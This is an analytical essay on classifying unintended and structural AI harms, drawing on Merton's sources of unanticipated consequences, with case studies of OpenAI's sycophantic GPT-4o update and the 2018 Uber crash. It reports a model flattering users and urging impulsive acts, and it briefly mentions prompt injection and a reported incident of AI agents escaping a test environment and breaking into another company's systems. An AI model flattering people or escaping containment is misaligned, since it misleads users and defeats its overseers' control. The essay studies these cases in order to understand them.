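# Classifying AI harms that no one intends

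## What it means for an AI harm to be unintended, unforeseen or structural

Some of the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) causes results from many separate decisions, none of them made to cause it. Social media companies, for example, built programs to choose posts that would hold users' attention, and users clicked on what interested them. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, reports a widespread belief that these programs also gradually moved users' preferences towards more extreme material, and so helped to polarise politics. The size of that effect is uncertain, but if the belief is right, whole countries became more divided without any company planning it or any user asking for it.

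Researchers classify AI harms because the remedy depends on the cause. A court can punish a fraudster and an engineer can repair a faulty program, but neither remedy does much about a harm that other people's choices would have caused anyway. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether anyone wanted the result, whether anyone foresaw it, and whether any single person, firm or AI system could have prevented it.

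Many of the basic ideas about unintended outcomes come from three social scientists who were not writing about AI. Robert Merton, an American sociologist, asked in a 1936 essay why people so often fail to foresee the results of their purposeful actions. He looked for the causes mainly in the individual and largely set aside systems of interacting people. Raymond Boudon, a French sociologist, wrote in 1977 about "composition effects", collective results that no participant sought. He traced them to how individual actions combine, so a participant may foresee the result and still contribute to it. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, built models in the 1970s of how individual choices add up across a population. In the best known, residents who would be content in a mixed neighbourhood end up in segregated ones. No published work appears to apply the ideas of all three to AI.

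### Aims and expectations

An action is purposive if a person sees more than one way to act and chooses one because they expect it to serve a goal. Whatever they choose will have other results too. A result is intended if it was one of the person's aims, and anticipated if they foresaw it.

| | Anticipated | Unanticipated |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | A fraudster imitates a relative's voice with AI and obtains money | Empty |
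| Unintended | A firm cuts testing short to keep up with rivals, knowing that this makes accidents more likely | An AI tool takes a joke for advice and passes it on to a user |

The cell for intended but unanticipated results must be empty, because nobody can aim at a result without having it in mind. A gambler who buys a lottery ticket does not think a win is likely, but has the possibility in mind, which is enough for a win to count as anticipated.

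Discussions of unintended consequences mostly concern surprises. They tend to leave out a common kind of result, one that the actor foresaw, did not want, and accepted. For example, a doctor who prescribes a strong drug knows that it will make some patients ill. The doctor does not want this, but accepts it because the benefit is greater.

Vocabulary is part of the reason for the neglect. Merton's 1936 essay was about "unanticipated" consequences, meaning results that the actor had failed to foresee. In his later and more widely read *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he used "unintended" and "unanticipated" interchangeably. Many social scientists did the same, and "unintended consequence" came to suggest that nobody had foreseen the result. That suggestion can suit people who did foresee it. Daniel Ellsberg, a former US defence analyst, argued in *Papers on the War* (1972) that advisers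 had warned American presidents about Vietnam, and that the presidents knowingly went ahead because the alternatives looked worse in the short run.

The distinction matters because better forecasting and testing can prevent unforeseen harms, but they add little when a firm already knows that an early release is dangerous. In that case, one has to find out why the firm went ahead. It may have judged that waiting was worse, taken a chance, or expected the harm to fall on other people.

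A harm can also move from one cell to another. Kilian writes that nobody was watching for the effects of content selection on voting or on teenage suicide until the technology had reached a certain sophistication, so until then the effects were a surprise. Once a company had evidence of them, it foresaw any further harm from the same program, even if it had not changed the code. When many people contribute to a harm, it is classified separately for each of them, since an engineer may foresee what a director does not. Whether a company can intend or foresee anything apart from its members is a further question.

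### Accident, misuse and misalignment

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents in machine learning as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real systems. Misuse is harm that comes from people using AI unethically, most clearly when they mean to do damage. By the end of the 2010s, writers on AI safety usually divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse.

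Misalignment includes some harms that others classify as accidents. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the term for cases in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and calls it a mistake if the system did not know that its output would lead to such harm. "Knowingly" here covers any reason for the harmful output that is present in the system or its training, including a bias that the system could not put into words. By this definition, a lending program that turns down applicants from minority groups more often than others is misaligned, while a system that recommends glue for sticking cheese to pizza because it failed to recognise sarcasm has made a mistake. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, notes that some taxonomies treat misalignment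 as a separate category and others as a kind of accident.

David Krueger's *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) raises a more basic objection to pairing accident with misuse. It concerns existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or its prospects. Almost nobody wants that, so "misuse" is the wrong word. But Krueger thinks "accident" makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable and excuses developers who should have known better. Krueger expects developers to accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves. The resulting harm would be unintended but anticipated, and neither word fits that combination well.

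Several readers disagreed about the word "accident". One pointed out that an official commission reported on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, thought Krueger's preferred alternative, "structural", was more dangerous because it sounds as if no particular person or organisation was at fault.

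A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) recommends using lawyers' finer scale for AI. It runs from intent, through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect) and negligence (a chance the actor should have known about), to accident, which nobody could have expected the actor to foresee. In the table above, oblique intent and recklessness both belong in the neglected cell, while negligence and accident are the two kinds of surprise. The scale applies to one actor at a time, so it helps less when a thousand actors were each slightly reckless.

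### Structural risk

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) introduced the idea of structural risk to the debate on AI. It argues that the categories of accident and misuse both direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the system that misbehaved or the person who abused it, though the chain of causes is often much longer. Its example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this contributed to the outbreak and scale of the war. If that reading is correct, the railways did great harm while running as designed and without anyone misusing them.

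People who think about misuse look to change a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, while those who think about accidents look to change an engineer's patience, competence or caution. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations any one such change would leave the risk much the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Clarke and Whittlestone explain that this is because many people might set off the slide, and preventing it would mean stopping every one of them.

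In this account, AI changes the situation in which people make decisions, and that situation in turn changes what people do with AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use nuclear deterrence as an example of AI changing the situation. Deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack, but better data collection and processing might allow one state to find another's missiles and submarines. A state that feared this would be under pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if its aims were purely defensive. If war followed, AI would have made it more likely, even if no autonomous weapons were used. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also cite monopoly, job losses and the erosion of privacy as possible results of this kind.

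Competition and career pressure lead people to take risks with AI. Engineers at Uber, for example, turned off the emergency brake of a self-driving car that later killed someone in 2018. States face similar pressure. Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, thought that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from operating at machine speed. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) locates the pressure inside the developer's organisation. It argues that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards failure, without negligence or malice, because the drift occurs through those procedures. The argument is an analogy based on a pattern in three earlier technological disasters, but it implies that completed safety checks are not proof of safety.

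Shah and colleagues at DeepMind define structural risks as harms that arise from the dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems. Their definition includes a counterfactual test. A harm is structural only if a change in one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

The same document later describes structural risks differently, as harms that no human or AI intends and whose cause extends over so long a period that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. The two descriptions do not cover all the same cases. Suppose hundreds of AI agents jam a network within seconds by reacting to one another. Removing one agent would change nothing, so the harm fits the counterfactual definition, but it happens much too fast to fit the later one. Harms that people intend can also fit the counterfactual definition.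 If a thousand swindlers each use AI to rob a few victims, stopping one swindler barely reduces the total loss, although all of them mean to do harm.

Kilian, who revised *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* in May 2025, sorts structural risks by where the chain of causes begins:

- Antecedent structural causes are social conditions that come before the AI hazard. Under pressure from competitors, a firm releases a model before it has tested it thoroughly.
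- Antecedent AI system causes begin with the technology, which then alters society. Kilian's main example is the selection of content on social media.
- Deleterious feedback loops join the two. Firms hurry to stay ahead, governments invest for reasons of national security, and the investment makes the firms hurry more.

These classes help trace how a risk builds up, but they are less useful for deciding which risks are structural. Kilian lists the use of AI to design a biological weapon under AI system causes, though most people would call that misuse. The definition behind the classes is also very broad. It covers the dynamics that arise from developing and deploying advanced AI within society, and it is hard to name an AI risk that falls outside it. Kilian concedes that choosing a starting point is something of a chicken-and-egg problem.

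### Two hard cases for the counterfactual test

DeepMind's test is the sharpest of these proposals, but it gives trouble when a harm has one dominant contributor. Suppose one company's system produces 80 per cent of a harm and fifty small companies produce the rest. If the large company changed its conduct, most of the harm would disappear, but not all of it. Read strictly, the test makes this a structural harm, because no single change would have prevented it. It is not structural on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's looser wording, which concerns whether one agent could significantly reduce the chance of harm. The looser wording gives the more sensible answer here, since a regulator with limited time should plainly focus on the large company. The strict reading fails because it counts only complete prevention and ignores large reductions in harm.

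Even the 80 per cent figure assumes that everyone else carries on as before. If the large company's customers would move to its rivals, the reduction might be closer to 10 per cent. Anyone who applies the test therefore has to state whether they assume that others would respond.

Logicians who study responsibility avoid the problem by setting a very demanding standard. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) holds an agent responsible for an outcome only if the agent could have taken an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. The paper's example is a collision between a car and a lorry at a traffic light. The car's driver could have guaranteed safety by continuing through the yellow light, but no action by the lorry driver would have guaranteed it. The crash came from the interaction of two people, but it is not structural in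 DeepMind's sense because a single change by one of them would have prevented it.

Responsibility is also hard to assign when a harm has more causes than it needed. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) gives the example of two factories beside a body of water. If the fish die only when both factories dump their waste, either factory can save them by holding back. If one factory's waste is enough to kill them, neither factory can guarantee their survival, because the other may still dump. When both dump in this second case, each can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway, even though the two factories together are the whole cause.

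The same thing happens with AI agents, and somebody may arrange it on purpose. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for keeping evidence about groups of AI agents, describes an adversary who spreads one harmful act over many redundant agents, so that removing any one of them averts almost none of the harm. It proposes comparing the harm averted by removing the entire group with the harm averted by removing agents one at a time. A large gap indicates that the combination of agents caused the harm. There is no such gap in a chain where each agent passes work to the next, because any agent could have stopped the harm. The adversary's case also shows that someone may have intended an over-determined harm, even though no single agent could have prevented it.

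Whether a harm counts as structural also depends on how it is described. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) gives an example with three factories and three lakes. If the harm is the death of the fish in Lake B, one factory could have avoided it by dumping its waste in Lake A, but if the harm is the death of fish in any of the lakes, no factory could have prevented it alone. Similarly, a firm may be able to keep its own AI product from displacing the workers of one town but unable to keep AI from displacing workers somewhere. A vague description therefore makes it too easy to classify a harm as structural.

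One repair is to look for the smallest group of actors whose joint change would have prevented the harm, instead of testing each actor alone. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a related measure in 2004. If *k* other changes are needed before one actor's choice becomes decisive, that actor's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). In an 11–0 vote, five other voters must switch sides before a given vote decides the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, it is 1 for each member of the majority. Each actor's degree of responsibility shrinks as the number of contributors grows but never reaches zero, which fits common sense better than concluding that no one contributed to the harm.

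### A category of risks or a way of looking at them

Some authors use "structural", or its near-synonym "systemic", to name a category of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. It warns that these categories overlap. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, is stricter because its coders assign each incident to only one layer, the first at which harm occurred. The layers are the system's own behaviour, the interaction between people and the system, and wider systems such as labour markets and institutions.

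Such a rule makes it possible to count incidents and compare years. But the label records where a harm appeared without recording why. A fatal crash that resulted from a company's rush to market would be classified under the system's own behaviour. A low count of systemic incidents is therefore weak evidence that incentives seldom matter.

Treating structural risks as a separate category also lets people exclude them. Shah and colleagues leave them out of their plan because they often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot supply alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* does not aim to cover them either. It checked its list of risks against the 300 most recent entries in a database of AI incidents and found nothing missing except cases that involved other kinds of AI or did no very significant harm. That check is weak evidence about structural risks, because a database of incidents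 is poorly suited to recording slow changes that have no date and no single system behind them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) judged in March 2026 that the structural risks of AI agents were mostly theoretical and had not yet materialised, which makes sense only if such risks form a separate category.

Clarke and Whittlestone hold that "structural" is primarily a perspective, which involves examining how incentives make even competent and well-meaning people more likely to act in ways that end in harm. Because this perspective can be applied to any risk, including accidents and misuse, the question of what share of AI risk is structural has no sensible answer. One can instead ask how important structural causes are to a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. Krueger's claim that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural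 would need to be reworded in these terms before anyone could test it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) has the same difficulty with its "sociotechnical" class of risks, which overlaps with its other classes because all AI in use operates in a social setting. Kilian calls structural risk a distinct category early in the paper but later suggests that it is clearer as a perspective. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves described it as a perspective, and DeepMind's authors state that their four areas are not a categorisation.

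The case for treating "structural" as a perspective is stronger, because a single disaster can involve a malicious user, a careless engineer and a market that rewarded haste, and nobody knows how to work out which was "mostly" to blame. But a perspective that fits every risk doesn't help distinguish one risk from another, which people who allocate money or draft rules need to do. Clarke and Whittlestone therefore let an author define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided that the author makes this clear and accepts that the boundary will be vague. Stating the definition is also important because the word has other meanings. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) uses "structural harms" for those of entrenched bias and institutional inequality, and "emergent" for harms from feedback and interaction.

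Treating "structural" as a category means giving each case one label and setting a rule for where categories begin and end. Someone who treats it as a perspective instead records separately who intended what, who foresaw the harm, what incentives they faced, and how many of them would have had to act differently to prevent it. An incident database could do both by keeping its single label for where the harm appeared and adding a field for the mechanism that produced it.

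## Ignorance and error

In his 1936 essay, Merton dealt mainly with isolated acts, in which one actor pursues one purpose, and largely set systems aside. He called the items on his list factors. Several usually combine to produce an unexpected outcome, and none explains a concrete case alone, so an investigator who finds ignorance behind a failed product launch should also look for error.

Merton was writing mainly about single acts, and he pointed out that an unforeseen result may be welcome. Some later writers credit him with a stronger claim. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, for instance, cites his essay for the view that any system of purposive action inevitably has unanticipated consequences that run counter to its aims.

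### Ignorance, chance and the cost of foresight

Merton used "ignorance" to mean the limit that existing knowledge puts on prediction. Knowledge of human behaviour usually gives rough odds for a range of possible results. A bank may know that 3 in 100 borrowers of a certain kind will default, but not which three. People predict from past cases that they treat as alike, but no two cases are quite alike, and sometimes a difference they ignored decides the result.

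An explanation that blames a surprise on ignorance is useful only if it names the missing fact and shows that somebody could have found it in time. After a failure, someone will say that if only we had known enough, we would have seen it coming. Merton objected that "enough" here just means "enough to see it coming", which makes the remark a tautology. It is true of every surprise, so it can't explain why a particular one happened.

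Merton used the term "chance consequences" for results that no general knowledge would have helped anyone foresee. They come from the interplay of so many circumstances that even a rough prediction would require exact knowledge of countless details. An expert on road safety knows that fog causes pile-ups but cannot name the lorry that will start the next one. Merton thought that chance consequences should perhaps be kept apart from ignorance, since they depend on what people could conceivably know rather than on what they actually know.

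That hesitation helps explain why summaries of the essay differ on how many sources it lists. Econlib, an online economics library, gives the usual count of five. Mica (2015), in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, says there are five but names six, with complexity between ignorance and error. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner also separated complexity from ignorance. According to Santa Clara University's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Technology*, he listed complexity, dynamics, "intransparence", and ignorance together with mistaken hypotheses as the features that make a real system impossible to understand fully.

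Ignorance and complexity are worth separating because their remedies differ, even if a person who can't predict a complex system is arguably ignorant of how its parts interact. Research reduces ignorance about a part, but complexity can remain after engineers understand every part. For example, AI agents that each passed their tests can behave unexpectedly as a group. In such cases, releasing a system gradually and being able to withdraw it quickly helps more than studying each part further.

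Predicting results also takes time that could be spent acting, and Merton remarked that an economy of social engineers would be no more practicable than one of laundrymen. Emergencies force people to act on estimates, and even without one, someone who waits until all doubt has gone will never act. Merton had no sympathy, though, for enthusiasts of action who used this as an excuse not to think at all. His argument implies that some unforeseen harm is unavoidable if people are to act at all, and that an actor can be criticized only for having stopped looking too early. Whether they stopped too early depends on what would have been lost by looking for another week and on whether the harm is reversible.

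### Error and habit

An ignorant person lacks a belief that would have helped, while a person in error holds a false one. Merton thought error might be as common as ignorance and named four points at which it can occur in an action. People can misjudge the present situation, wrongly infer the future one, choose the wrong course of action, or carry out the right one badly.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a healthcare program whose developers made the first error. The program was meant to find the patients who most needed extra care, and the developers used past healthcare costs to measure how ill each patient was. In the United States, far less is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers were explicitly concerned about bias but did not see that their choice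 of measure had introduced it. A hospital could make the other three errors by assuming that next year's patients will resemble last year's, using an accurate ranking to decide whose appointments to cut, or installing an outdated version by mistake.

Merton paid particular attention to habit. When a procedure has worked several times, people repeat it without deliberating and stop checking whether the conditions that made it work still hold. Habits usually succeed, which makes them reasonable to have and hard to question, but they can fail when conditions change and nobody checks. He also counted as error the neglect of a relevant part of a situation, which can range from carelessness to a determined refusal to consider it.

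### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of one such failure. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

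The problem was partly caused by how OpenAI used its customers' ratings. The company first trains a model on examples of good answers, then scores answers the model writes and trains it to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with changes to memory and to the freshness of the training data, had weakened the main signal that was limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

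Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of behaviour, and the results looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to the new and old versions, and the small number of users given the new one seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published rules for the model discouraged the behaviour. It had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

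*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a less innocent account. The update, known internally as HH, had won the A/B test partly because people who used it were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and three employees said the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI says that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. How the harm is classified depends on what the testers reported. If the warning was only a vague unease, the company misread weak evidence, but if testers had named the problem, some people at OpenAI foresaw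 it and others overruled them.

Ignorance explains rather little on either account. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of human ratings in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the *Times* that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI lacked a measurement of this particular model. According to the *Times*, employees were already working on such a test, so foreseeing the problem would probably have required only some delay.

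Neither OpenAI nor the *Times* uses Merton's terms, but his four points fit the case well:

- OpenAI misjudged the present situation when it took a thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer without measuring how often flattery earned one.
- It drew a poor inference about the future from a short trial. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, concedes that it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.
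- It chose to release the update in spite of the testers' doubts.
- Nothing suggests that it carried out the release badly. Engineers put the model they had chosen in front of users in two days and replaced it almost as fast.

Habit may have contributed too. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and the safety tests that could stop a release focused mostly on malicious users. By then, many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier. A review suited to earlier uses might easily miss the dangers of this one. This explanation is plausible, but nothing in the company's account shows that earlier successes were why it failed to add a test.

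The rollback restored a version from March, called GG, that was also sycophantic. According to the *Times*, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases. Once OpenAI knew that GG also flattered people, any further harm from that flattery was unintended but anticipated.

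### Did the users ask for flattery?

A user who presses thumbs-up approves one answer. Nobody who did so was asking for a chatbot that praised every idea, and the button gave users no way to object to the cumulative effect of a hundred answers. Training combined these approvals into a general tendency to flatter, which every user then encountered. On this view, the flattery resulted from many individually harmless choices, and calling it OpenAI's error would misidentify its source.

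Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in a model. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on people's ratings. Let *r* be the score that a reward model, trained on those ratings, gives to an answer. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

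old probability × *e*^(*βr*)

where *β* measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose that when a user holds a false belief, the original model agrees with it half the time. Suppose also that raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one choose the agreeing one 55 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning such choices into scores, the agreeing answer scores about 0.2 higher. If *β* is 1, the trained model agrees 55 per cent of the time, which simply matches the raters. If *β* is 5 it agrees about 73 per cent of the time, and if *β* is 10, about 88 per cent.

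Sycophancy rises exactly when agreement with false beliefs is positively correlated with the weight *e*^(*βr*) across the answers that the original model would have given. The effect is greatest where those answers varied most between agreeing and correcting, and almost disappears where the model already gave correct answers consistently. When training optimises strongly for high scores, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores may be enough to increase sycophancy, even if corrections score better on average. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting from the score a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic.

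In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) measured how much people prefer flattery, using three large collections of human ratings. They used an AI grader that agreed with human judges on about 92 per cent of a test sample. In the collection where the preference was strongest, raters preferred the more validating answer in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and ties were the most common result in all three.

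Much of the preference was also reasonable, because it concerned users who were right. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, results differed across the three collections. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of validation. In Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values, it was 2.3 points against validation. How much people appear to like flattery therefore depends a good deal on who is rating and what they think they are being asked. None of these data come from ChatGPT's own rating buttons, which also differ from these collections because a user usually rates one answer without seeing an alternative.

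These findings fit the mathematical explanation better than the idea that users demanded flattery, since strong training can amplify even a small bias. The study is also relevant to the April update's changes to memory. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

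Ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training, with three sycophancy tests. The models' sycophancy scores before preference training were at least 92 per cent of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues place more of the responsibility on developers, who select the text and example answers for the earlier stages.

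The models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how far the result carries over to a commercial system. Even if most of a model's sycophancy is there before preference training, a new reward signal can still make one version more sycophantic than the last, which is what OpenAI reported. But the result does fit the fact that GG was also sycophantic. Removing the April signal would not have removed whatever flattery came from earlier choices.

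The case therefore involved both aggregation and error. Pooling the ratings produced a pressure towards flattery that no user intended, and OpenAI mistakenly gave that pressure too much weight and then released the resulting model. OpenAI could have prevented the release on its own, since it set the weights, chose the tests and could withdraw the model, whereas no single user could have changed the outcome. So the harm isn't structural under the counterfactual test, even though millions of people's clicks contributed to it. A regulator would achieve more by asking how a company interprets its ratings than by teaching users to rate more carefully.

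### How organisations get used to danger

An organisation can also learn the wrong lesson from its own successes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called one form of this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Because each shuttle returned safely, managers came to treat the erosion as normal. The night before the launch, engineers warned that the seals might fail in the cold, but their superiors overruled them.

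This resembles habit as Merton describes it, in which people fail to notice that conditions have changed. But people at NASA did notice the damage, recorded it and gradually redefined it as acceptable.

Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay that Willison (2025) discussed on his weblog. Rehberger was concerned with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. As long as no such attack has done spectacular damage, companies may keep treating the weakness as tolerable.

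*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* extends the idea to the companies that build the most advanced models, and finds four mechanisms in earlier disasters:

- Pressure to produce shifts the burden of proof, so that the people who urge caution have to show that a launch is dangerous.
- Past success gives false assurance.
- The division of labour keeps warnings from the people with power to act on them. At Three Mile Island, operators had dealt with small faults informally for years without reporting them.
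- Regulators grow too close to the firms they oversee. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019.

According to the paper, all four are present at AI companies: they race one another, treat good test results and uneventful releases as proof of safety, lose safety researchers who complain that products come first, and largely define and enforce their own rules. The most recent example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The theory requires that the company had grown used to weaker safeguards, but the incident shows only that a safeguard failed.

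The paper acknowledges that its evidence is consistent with normalisation, but also with companies learning under difficult conditions, and that a drift towards disaster can be fully documented only after the disaster. It uses the three historical cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so they show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. AI failures are also harder to inspect than a worn seal, and AI companies discuss their own dangers more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

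It does propose a test, in which researchers could compare companies' revisions to their published safety policies with the events that preceded them. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety. If they are normalising risk, revisions should follow moves by competitors and make the policies more permissive. This is a good idea, though the two explanations may be hard to separate in practice because a rival's new model often brings new information about safety.

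In the GPT-4o case, the burden of proof fell on the testers, as the theory predicts. The good numbers counted in favour of release, and the testers had only their impressions to set against them. But normalisation happens over time, so one decision cannot establish it. One would need to know whether OpenAI had accepted a little more flattery with each earlier update, and the sycophancy of the March version only hints that it had.

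Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind disasters were well known beforehand, but that organisations did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons. They therefore reject the idea that disasters are freak accidents. The causes they name include constant rush, cultures that discourage people from reporting bad news, and the habit of pushing responsibility down to operators. They also stress that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. By contrast, the paper on normalisation holds that the people who approved the Challenger launch sincerely believed it was safe.

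Both accounts of Challenger are partly true because they describe different people. The engineers who objected foresaw the danger, while the managers had persuaded themselves that it was acceptable. Better information might have helped the managers, but the engineers already had it and needed the power to stop the launch.

Kroll and colleagues therefore put less faith in appointing official critics than in deciding beforehand what will happen when a critic objects. Experiments with devil's advocates have found limited effects when the dissent is not authentic. Engineers who keep large websites running offer a more promising model. They agree with management in advance on how much failure is tolerable, and when a service exceeds that limit, new features have to wait. Managers can usually override the rule, but they have to do so openly and explain why afterwards. After the GPT-4o affair, OpenAI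 made a similar promise to block releases over behaviour problems even if A/B tests looked good.

The support for such remedies comes mainly from case histories chosen because they ended in disaster. These leave out the many firms that must have rushed their work and silenced bad news without causing one. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of many proposed practices, including the now common documentation of models and datasets, still need testing. They also point out a difficulty in all safety research, which is that an accident proves something was wrong but a year without one does not rule out faults.

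Near misses partly solve this problem because they provide evidence of danger before anyone is badly hurt. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that outside auditors check whether a company actively looks for such warnings, in addition to reading its policies. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for easy, protected ways to report them and a routine for turning each report into a new test or a policy change. OpenAI had such warnings in March 2025, when its leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Sam Altman, the chief executive, asked colleagues to look into the emails, but the company still released the April update without testing for sycophancy.

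## Immediate interest, basic values and predictions that alter the outcome

Ignorance and error are faults in what a person knows or believes. Merton identifies three more sources of unanticipated consequences, which can affect even well-informed people. The first is the "imperious immediacy of interest," in which someone wants an immediate result so badly that they do not consider what else their action will do. The second is basic values, where a person feels bound by duty to act and so does not ask about the consequences. The third is the self-altering prediction, a public forecast that changes the conduct it describes.

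One way to distinguish these three causes from ignorance and error is to ask what the actor would have done if given the missing fact. An ignorant person would have used it, and a mistaken person would have used it once convinced. Someone absorbed in a deadline or a duty may already have had access to the fact and never looked at it. A forecaster may have had every relevant fact on the day of the forecast, and been wrong only because publishing the forecast added a new one.

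### Serving one goal at the expense of the others

Merton thought that acting on an immediate interest could be rational in a narrow sense. A manufacturer that needs cash this month can raise it by selling its best machines, but it also wants to make goods to sell next year. Because an action has many effects and a person has many goals, an action that serves one goal may hinder others. People are less likely to check for these other effects when they strongly want the immediate result.

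Merton's category covers a short-sighted decision only if the firm never considered the later losses. If the manufacturer worked out next year's losses and sold the machines anyway, it made a trade-off, perhaps a poor one, rather than an oversight. The two cases are hard to tell apart afterwards, because the machines are gone in both and people who knowingly took a risk have good reason to say that it never occurred to them.

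### The Uber crash of March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an autonomous vehicle. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel and was supposed to be ready to take over.

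In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg; the system classified her as a vehicle, not in the car's path |
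| 5.2 | Classified her as an unknown object and assumed she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
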